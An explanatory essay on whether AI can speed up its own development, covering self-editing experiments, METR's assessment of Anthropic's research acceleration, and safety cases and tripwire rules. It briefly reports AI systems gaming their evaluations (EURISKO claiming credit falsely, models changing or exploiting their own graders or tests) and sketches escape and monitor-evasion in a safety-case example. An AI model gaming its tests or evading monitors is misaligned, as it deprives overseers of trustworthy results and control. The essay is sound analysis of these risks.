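Here α₁ is the weight that the first generation gives to outside data, α₂ the weight in the second generation, and so on. If every generation gives outside data a weight of 10%, about 12% of the original error remains after 20 generations. If every weight is zero, all of the original error remains.

The process can still work if the weight shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. With weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 generations, but with weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error never goes away. The formula leaves out the new errors that each generation adds, so a real process would need more correction. The outside information can come from people or from an automatic check.

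The same problem arises when a model revises its answers instead of its training. According to Zhang and colleagues, models that criticise and rewrite their own work stop improving after a few attempts. Without outside feedback, they often make their reasoning worse.

In a preprint of November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights, then tested it on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. The Rio Times reports that accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points when there was no outside check before the model submitted its edit. In a second set-up, the best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, but the average gain across all ten sessions was again only about 1.1 points, counting sessions without a submission as zero. The larger figure therefore reflects the chance to make several attempts and keep the best one.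 Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves.

A checker can't catch mistakes that it shares with the model it is checking. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model judged its own answers and approved more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers. In 14 of the 90 studies, the AI system could change its own grader or tests, and in eight of those the authors reported no fixed outside standard for checking the changes.

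A system can also learn to exploit its test. EURISKO, a self-modifying program from 1981, learned to claim credit for discoveries it had not made, according to Huxiu. Hidden tests reduced this kind of cheating in AIDE² but didn't eliminate it. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test in which agents have ten hours to train a language model on one chip, forbids training on the exam questions or submitting a different model. If an AI judge detects either, the agent gets only the score of the untrained model.

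### Research that is hard to score

In nearly all of these experiments, a computer can check whether the AI has succeeded. Chen and colleagues found that 72% of the 90 studies were in areas where answers can be checked, and every task in *Singularity-Bench* has a numerical result. The researchers had already chosen the problem and decided what would count as progress, which is a large part of the job in a working laboratory.

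Experiments that let the AI decide more have had weaker results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, which thinks of an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this result shows that the system can produce an acceptable paper, but not that it can produce an important one.

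A larger trial ran from August to November 2026 on the research platform alphaXiv. Nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, with code and data, as the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes. Two AI judges, who did not know which papers were whose, compared 202 of them with recent papers by people:

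| Average score out of 10 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Support for the claims | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

AI judges may prefer the way AI systems write, which would inflate the agents' lead in the first two rows. The last two rows are stronger evidence, because people came out ahead despite any such preference. The gaps there are small, though, and nobody yet knows which papers will matter. People set the general directions and the budgets, and afterwards had to decide which results deserved attention. Within those directions, the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests.

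Agents behave similarly when asked to improve AI. Huxiu reports that most still don't change the core of the algorithm on AI4AI-Bench, which tests whether they can design better learning algorithms. Epoch AI has tried to measure the ability to innovate with InnovationEval. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No" based on the early evidence.

This weakness may not last, because a good choice of research direction eventually leads to a better model, and developers can measure how good the model is. But observing each result may take months and a large training run, while a coding agent can test its program in seconds.

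## How much AI is speeding up research at the companies that build it

The experiments above mostly gave AI agents a small model and a few hours or days. At the leading companies, AI systems help to build the largest models, and almost all public information about their effect has come from the companies themselves. The main exception is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the research organisation METR published on 5 November after an investigation inside the company.

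METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR has much weaker evidence about how much of that acceleration is due to AI.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they also saw how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become and how much it spent on running AI agents. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information.

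The test scores included those of models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to these models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

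Most of the team settled on a rate about twice the earlier one, but METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. These numbers are the team's judgement, not a statistical confidence interval.

METR had thought that a large acceleration would be surprising, because discoveries get harder to find and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. A much faster pace would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. Because METR changed its view despite this expectation, its conclusion is more credible than the same conclusion from people who had predicted it, although much of the evidence that changed its view is secret.

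### The index behind the estimate

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few models and tests link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with scores on Epoch's index.

Both indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In its simplest form:

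share of questions solved = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and e is about 2.718. The method can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

The formula also shows why the scale becomes unreliable when tests are too easy. A rise from 50% to 62% on a test is the same gain in ability as a rise from 97% to about 98.1%. Near the top, a few lucky answers or faulty questions can therefore change a model's estimated ability a lot. In *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne notes that most of the tests were already too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which came before the three unreleased models.

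METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. But Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale.

The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The published scores therefore make a faster rate likely, but they do not establish that it doubled.

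The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, and that error would account for part of its apparent acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to well-known tests, in which case Anthropic's models better reflect real progress. METR doesn't claim to know which is right.

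METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. That would also exaggerate the later acceleration. If a more representative baseline were a third higher, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.4-fold.

All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, where a computer or a language model can grade the answer. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that acceleration may be smaller on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Progress on well-specified tasks could double in speed while judgement about people, politics or research directions improved at its old pace. METR also says that AECI might instead understate progress, because it has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

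### More computing, more staff or more AI

Companies usually get better models by training them with more computing power. If that power grows by the same percentage each year, an index like AECI should rise at a roughly steady rate. For computing power to make the index rise faster, its own growth rate would have to increase. METR had Anthropic's figures for training computation and says it is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration.

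This rules out the most obvious explanation other than AI, but not all the others. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, run more experiments or had better ideas. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Claude Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend, and Anthropic likewise attributed the jump to advances by human researchers, according to hugobowne.

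METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, other causes would have raised the rate to 1.2 times its earlier level, and AI would have raised it from 1.2 to 2. If AI supplied only just over half of the increase, other causes would have raised the rate to nearly 1.5. If progress was only 1.3 times as fast, an 80% share would mean that AI raised the rate from 1.06 to 1.3, a modest effect.

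The 80% is a subjective estimate, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI. Brinsa reports that the company's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic employees reported much larger gains in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program. Voting with emoji, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

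Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast, because an employee who finishes a day's programming in an hour may still have to wait until the next day for the experiment. Whitfill and Wu use a formula for research effort that combines labour and computing. If the two have equal weights, 12 times as much labour with the same amount of computing multiplies effort by 3.5 if σ is 1, but only by 1.8 if σ is 0.5.

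There is also good reason to doubt the answers. Anthropic's staff claimed a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the speed-up in their labour at about 1.55 times, which was a low-confidence guess. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it worded its questions.

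Controlled trials could in principle give better estimates. In early 2025, METR timed experienced open-source programmers and found that tasks took 19% *longer* when they were allowed to use AI. METR (2026) reported in February on a later trial with newer tools. When allowed to use AI, returning participants finished tasks in about 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits in about 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

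METR thinks the later trial understates the benefit, because the programmers and tasks that gain most from AI may be missing from it. The trial is also of little use for judging how much AI helped Anthropic's staff in October 2026, because they had much stronger models. A better test would randomly give some research teams the newest model and others an older one, then compare what they achieved. It would be expensive, and the teams would have to avoid sharing results. Without something like it, though, any figure for AI's share will remain largely a matter of judgement.

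METR is more confident in its finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. Researchers described "signs of life" and expected more soon. For now, the evidence is about people working faster with AI, while claim C, that AGI would design better successors, is about AI that could do the whole job.

### The companies' own measures

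Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of how far AI has taken over their research, and each counts something different.

| Measure | What it counts | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Share of the code merged into Anthropic's production software | A "large majority" in August 2026 |
| Work that Claude "leads" | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D that Claude leads under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |
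| Acceleration in the Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's estimate of its speed-up | At least 1.5 |
| Acceleration in the Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's estimate of its speed-up | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Ability to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | Reached in September 2026, according to OpenAI |

The first row comes from Anthropic's August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The share of code written by AI reflects only programming, which is one part of research. If programming took up 30% of a researcher's time and AI did all of it instantly, the researcher would get through work about 1.4 times as fast. The gain could be larger if faster programming made new kinds of experiment worthwhile, or smaller if somebody had to spend the saved time checking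 the code.

The share of work that Claude leads is a more relevant measure because it covers research as well as programming. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends on how they judge their own contribution. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken on. Companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first, so the share could rise quickly and then stall.

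Companies publish system cards with new models to describe the models' abilities and risks. Anthropic's acceleration estimates have risen from one card to the next, and METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher still. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure exceeds the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models. The figures therefore don't independently confirm one another.

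Zvi concedes that, based only on the scores of public models, someone could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. If so, adding later models should have lowered the estimate. Instead, it rose from 1.7 to 1.9, which makes a lasting change in the rate more plausible.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. The version that METR read in private was less definite. Brinsa reports that one leading indicator in it implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, although Anthropic thought its central estimate more likely too high than too low. Anthropic's safety policy uses the term "dramatic acceleration" for a factor of 2, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section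 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold by July.

OpenAI's research intern milestone doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the company's research. A system could do several days' work on a well-defined task and still add little to the company's progress if people had to define every task and interpret the results. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and achieving that would be much stronger evidence for claim C.

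### What shows up in public data

The public version of the index is a partial check on Anthropic's figures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more training by trial and error. People developed those methods before the coding agents of 2026 existed, so the pace of progress can nearly double without a self-improvement loop.

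That change came about a year and a half before the one METR found at Anthropic, so it doesn't confirm METR's result. The public index also might not show a real acceleration at a single company.

Epoch's trend follows the best public model from any company, so a company that speeds up only enough to catch up with the others doesn't change it. Anthropic's newest models are also missing from the public data. If Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, or similar models, outsiders will be able to check METR's estimate against the public trend. The estimate will look too high if the models only continue the existing trend, and more plausible if the trend bends upwards.

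Commercial data can mislead in a similar way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster without either company needing to speed up.

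Naam's September guest post cites OpenAI's results on real research tasks from inside the company. He reads them as flat across recent models, and so as showing no acceleration. If he is right, models have been improving faster on well-specified tests than at the work that would drive a self-improvement loop. This would fit METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. It wouldn't refute the doubling, since an assistant can save a lot of time without being able to finish a project alone.

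### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Readers would need the estimates to work out whether the returns to research are above or below 1. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

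Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about.

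This is a reasonable argument, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same redactions. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. McCandlish promised the company would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks. That analysis could add detail but could not replace an outside check of the redacted evidence. Zvi suggests the US Congress demand the full report, which would let somebody examine it without giving it to competitors.

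METR's independence has limits too. It takes no payment from AI companies, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and making models safe.

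The published scores support an acceleration of anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. The narrower claim of about twofold depends partly on trusting a team that saw more evidence, disagreed internally and could not show its reasons. None of this suggests that METR's conclusion is wrong.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of one that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. The team had internal data and could question the people who run the training, so this finding is stronger evidence than the same finding from someone without that access. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

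METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, overstates this as no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration. That is a stronger claim, because models could keep improving at twice the old rate without ever reaching three times that rate. METR does infer a significant risk of faster acceleration, but it adds that it may be missing important bottlenecks.

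Anthropic's progress doesn't meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, because its outside inputs kept growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but steady growth still contributed to every new model. New staff may have contributed too.

A one-time gain from better AI tools could speed up the first year of progress as much as a strong feedback loop would. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and software efficiency each triple every year. In the growth model with λ and β both equal to 1, if AI tools raised research effort 3.5-fold once, on top of that growth, progress in the first year would be 1.9 times as fast as before. But the extra effort would use up the easier discoveries sooner, and progress would soon fall back towards its old rate.

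The table compares this with two other possibilities. Each number is the progress made in a year divided by the progress made in a year before the change.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single gain from better tools | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| A lasting higher rate | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| An acceleration that repeats every year | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 |

After one year, the rate of progress alone would not be enough to tell these cases apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* addresses the same problem by fitting trends of several shapes, including a straight line, a line with a single bend, and curves that keep getting steeper. A line with one bend and a steepening curve can fit a short series almost equally well. Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that extrapolation assumes the bottom row.

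A second year at about 1.9 would be evidence against the single gain, though a measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 might not clearly distinguish 1.9 from 1.2. The measurement would also need harder tests, because even a real acceleration would be hard to see on tests that models have nearly mastered. A third year well above 3 would be difficult to explain without some kind of feedback. The effects would be large even in the middle row, where Anthropic would make as much progress in three years as it would have made in 5.7 years at its earlier pace.

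A rising rate still wouldn't be enough to show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic might have spent its growing revenue on twice as many researchers and far more chips. Someone with access to its records would have to estimate how much those additions contributed and whether the rate would have kept rising without them. The most direct evidence would be a swap test on the company's own research, with equal staff support and computing power for the old and new models. For the loop to sustain itself, the new model's advantage would have to more than offset the greater difficulty of each further discovery.

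The next year's models will be especially informative because, as hugobowne notes, an index like AECI measures what went into building a model, not what the model will contribute to later ones. The scores of Models 2 to 4 therefore reflect help from earlier versions of Claude. If these models are much better research assistants, as Anthropic's staff believe, the effect should appear in the scores of the models that follow.

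Any speedup from AI should also appear in work that nobody designed as a test. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for METR, to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. The records of new algorithms are the most relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development, because better algorithms help make the next model better. Discoveries in the other fields could increase because more people were using capable models, even if progress in the models themselves had stopped accelerating.

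## Who must prove what before a decision is taken

How much evidence a decision needs depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, which has no bearing on whether a claim is true. Most people who insure their house don't expect it to burn down, but they buy insurance because a fire would ruin them and the premium is small. Similarly, a person can doubt that AI will ever improve itself beyond human control and still have good reason to want precautions against it.

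### When an unlikely harm justifies a precaution

A precaution is worth its cost when:

p × e × L > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss, e is the share of that loss that the precaution prevents, and C is the cost of the precaution, in the same units as L. Dividing both sides by e × L gives C ÷ (e × L) as the threshold that p must exceed.

Suppose the loss is 1,000, and a precaution costing 10 would halve it. The threshold is then 10 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 5% is fairly sure it won't happen, but the precaution still saves 25 on average and costs only 10.

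The probability in this formula is the chance of the harm, which is lower than the chance of an intelligence explosion. Someone might put the chance of a strong self-improvement loop at 20%, the chance that the resulting systems pursue aims that conflict with human ones at 30%, and the chance that people fail to stop them at 30%. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, just below the threshold. Other routes to the same harm, such as criminals using a powerful model for an attack, would raise the total.

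Each precaution has its own threshold. The costs and shares in this table are invented, and the loss is 1,000 in every row.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss averted | Worthwhile if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | 1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| A pause of several months | 10 | 0.5 | 2% |
| A ten-year ban | 200 | 0.8 | 25% |

The 25% threshold is too low for anyone who could choose the pause instead of the ban. Compared with the pause, the ban averts another 0.3 of the loss for another 190 in cost, which is worthwhile only if p exceeds 63%. A small probability can therefore justify low-cost precautions without justifying drastic ones. Monitoring also takes resources. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run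 the models it covers.

### Objections to the threshold

Delaying AI as a precaution can also cause deaths. If AI would soon help cure a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, a six-month delay could lead to 50,000 deaths, which should be counted in C. If they raised C from 10 to 100, the threshold would rise from 2% to 20%. Supporters of precaution reply that humanity would still get the cure after a delay but could not recover from a permanent catastrophe. This is true for humanity as a whole, but patients who die during the delay would never get the cure.

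The harm done by a delay also depends on what is slowing the cure. Conitzer quotes a post in which Anthropic argued that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and that bottlenecks outside the laboratory will determine how soon most people benefit. If hospitals and regulators have yet to use existing models, waiting a few months for a better one does little harm, but if the better model would have allowed the drug trial to start sooner, the cure reaches patients later by the full length of the delay.

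Another objection is that a large enough loss can justify acting on any speculation. If L is a billion instead of a thousand, the threshold falls to one in 50 million. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades his victim to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

A pause could also conceivably lead to disaster, by letting a reckless rival build the first superintelligence or by preventing the invention that would have stopped a pandemic. When the probabilities are that small, nobody can use the formula to tell whether a precaution reduces or increases the expected loss. It is reasonable to set such harms aside until somebody can describe how they would happen and support at least some of the steps with evidence. Runaway self-improvement meets that condition, because AI already does part of AI research and some estimates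 of the returns to research are high enough for self-improvement to accelerate. This is a reason to take p seriously, but not to assume that it is high.

The hardest problem is disagreement about p. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting a number on such risks. The formula partly avoids this problem, since people who disagree about the exact figure may still agree on whether it is above 2%. But if one expert says 0.5% and another says 20%, the formula doesn't settle which figure to use. The average is about 10%, which depends almost entirely on the higher figure and so rewards exaggeration. When the evidence can't settle whether p is above the threshold, the decision depends on who has to prove what.

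### Three rules

Under a licensing rule, developers must show that a system is safe enough before they go ahead. Most countries regulate new medicines this way. Field and colleagues quote the Beijing consensus, an international statement on AI, which comes close to such a rule for self-improvement: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." But approval is a weaker requirement than proof. Human judges often defer to a computer program that labels a defendant high-risk, and Conitzer suspects that people would find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouched for its successor.

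A licensing rule also requires people to agree on what developers have to show. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person assigned to the group declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others listed many conditions, ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so widely because the participants were imagining different outcomes.

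Under a liberty rule, critics must show danger before anyone restricts a developer. Most software reaches the public this way, and the rule protects useful products from unfounded fears. It works well when mistakes are small and people can correct them. But critics of advanced AI usually can't test a model before its release, and a disaster might be the first convincing proof of danger.

Under a tripwire rule, developers may proceed until an agreed warning sign appears, and must then show that going further is safe. Sceptics and believers can both accept this in advance, because a sceptic who expects the sign never to appear also expects the rule never to hold developers back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies of this type, which include conditions for halting development if the developer's safeguards are inadequate.

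A tripwire works only if the sign appears early enough. Suppose a company needs three months to recognise that its research has accelerated and two more to install safeguards. If each generation of models takes two months, the company will have finished two more generations before the safeguards are in place. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and added a week later that this had happened before.

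### Safety cases

A developer that has to show that its system is safe can write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that its risk is acceptable.

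A safety case for a training run might start with the claim that the model will do no serious harm outside the company's computers. Three claims could support it: the model has no route to the internet, monitors would catch an escape in time, and the model is unlikely to attempt one. The developer attaches evidence to each, such as the results of deliberate attempts to break out. A critic can reject a particular step without disputing the whole conclusion. The safeguards may fail together, because a model clever enough to escape may also be good at fooling monitors.

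Anthropic had an early version of this requirement. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes it as requiring an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The requirement would apply during training, which matters for self-improvement because a company could use a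 model to build its successor before a pre-release check took place.

卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the reviews would work. After the training team writes its case, another employee writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the case and independently assessing the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert. Auditors also get enough access to check the evidence.

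These procedures put the burden of persuasion on the people who want to train the model. But the people who decide whether they have met it work for the same company, which loses money when a run stops. The published guidelines also leave open how much risk is acceptable, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to proceed. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases, required a safety review before each new stage, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The rules therefore appear to have had some effect on what OpenAI did, although the company still decided for itself whether it had met them.

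### Anthropic's AI R&D threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, sets a threshold for automated research. According to Zinner, the company would reach it if it built a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helped double the pace of progress from the baseline rate.

Under the policy's strict baseline, Anthropic compares its pace of progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has ever made without such help. The pace itself must double, not just researchers' productivity, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

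The threshold applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* such a doubling. On 9 November, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

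A tripwire based on expectations can give earlier warning, since test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders then have to trust the company's forecasts. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from those models.

Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that version 3.0 of the policy removed an earlier commitment to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by both employees and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that the company aims to make its models harder to steal. *Anthropic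 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, argues that the company can change these plans at any time and that nothing in the policy is a true commitment.

The tripwire therefore leads to more security and reporting, but it doesn't make further development depend on proof of safety. Anthropic may add to it, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

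### METR's two reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues for its own assessment of the danger, and METR has reviewed two of them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the case rested on a staff survey, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR thought the argument did not address the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. A company that watches only for full automation could miss the period in which the loop becomes dangerous. METR reached the same conclusion in an updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk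 Report*, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, for reasons that Anthropic's report had not given. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do the research. The model had also been available for months with no public report that it had automated any key field, and somebody would probably have noticed if it had. Anthropic was right about the risk but had not met its burden of proof. An equally weak argument could have supported a false conclusion about a more capable model.

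Anthropic published its next risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, and that its best tests of the relevant tasks had become too easy. METR read the unredacted version and published its review in November. It thought the public version understated how much research had accelerated, and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its AI R&D threshold by 15 July.

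According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, later read METR's broader assessment of Anthropic's acceleration and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Experts with similar information could disagree because the pace was so close to the threshold and the definition requires judgements about causes and future trends. Such disagreement makes the threshold less useful as a warning sign.

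### When the company holds the evidence

Courts sometimes put the burden of proof on the side that has the relevant facts, because the other side has no way to find them. Courts may also infer that a party who withholds evidence is hiding something damaging. AI companies hold most of the facts about their own research, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of the company's acceleration.

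Readers can infer little from the redactions alone about whether the evidence is alarming. Suppose a company would withhold damaging evidence 90% of the time and harmless evidence 80% of the time, since both could help competitors. Learning that it withheld something would then raise the odds that the evidence is damaging by a factor of only about 1.1. But the company can't expect to persuade the public with evidence it won't show. If Anthropic has the burden of proof, the redacted pages don't help it meet that burden with the public, though they might with METR.

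Under a liberty rule, the same secrecy helps the company, because critics have to prove danger and the company can withhold the evidence they would need. Demanding proof from critics is fair only if somebody independent can see that evidence. This may explain why disclosure has broader support than fixed limits. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on regulatory "red lines", but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

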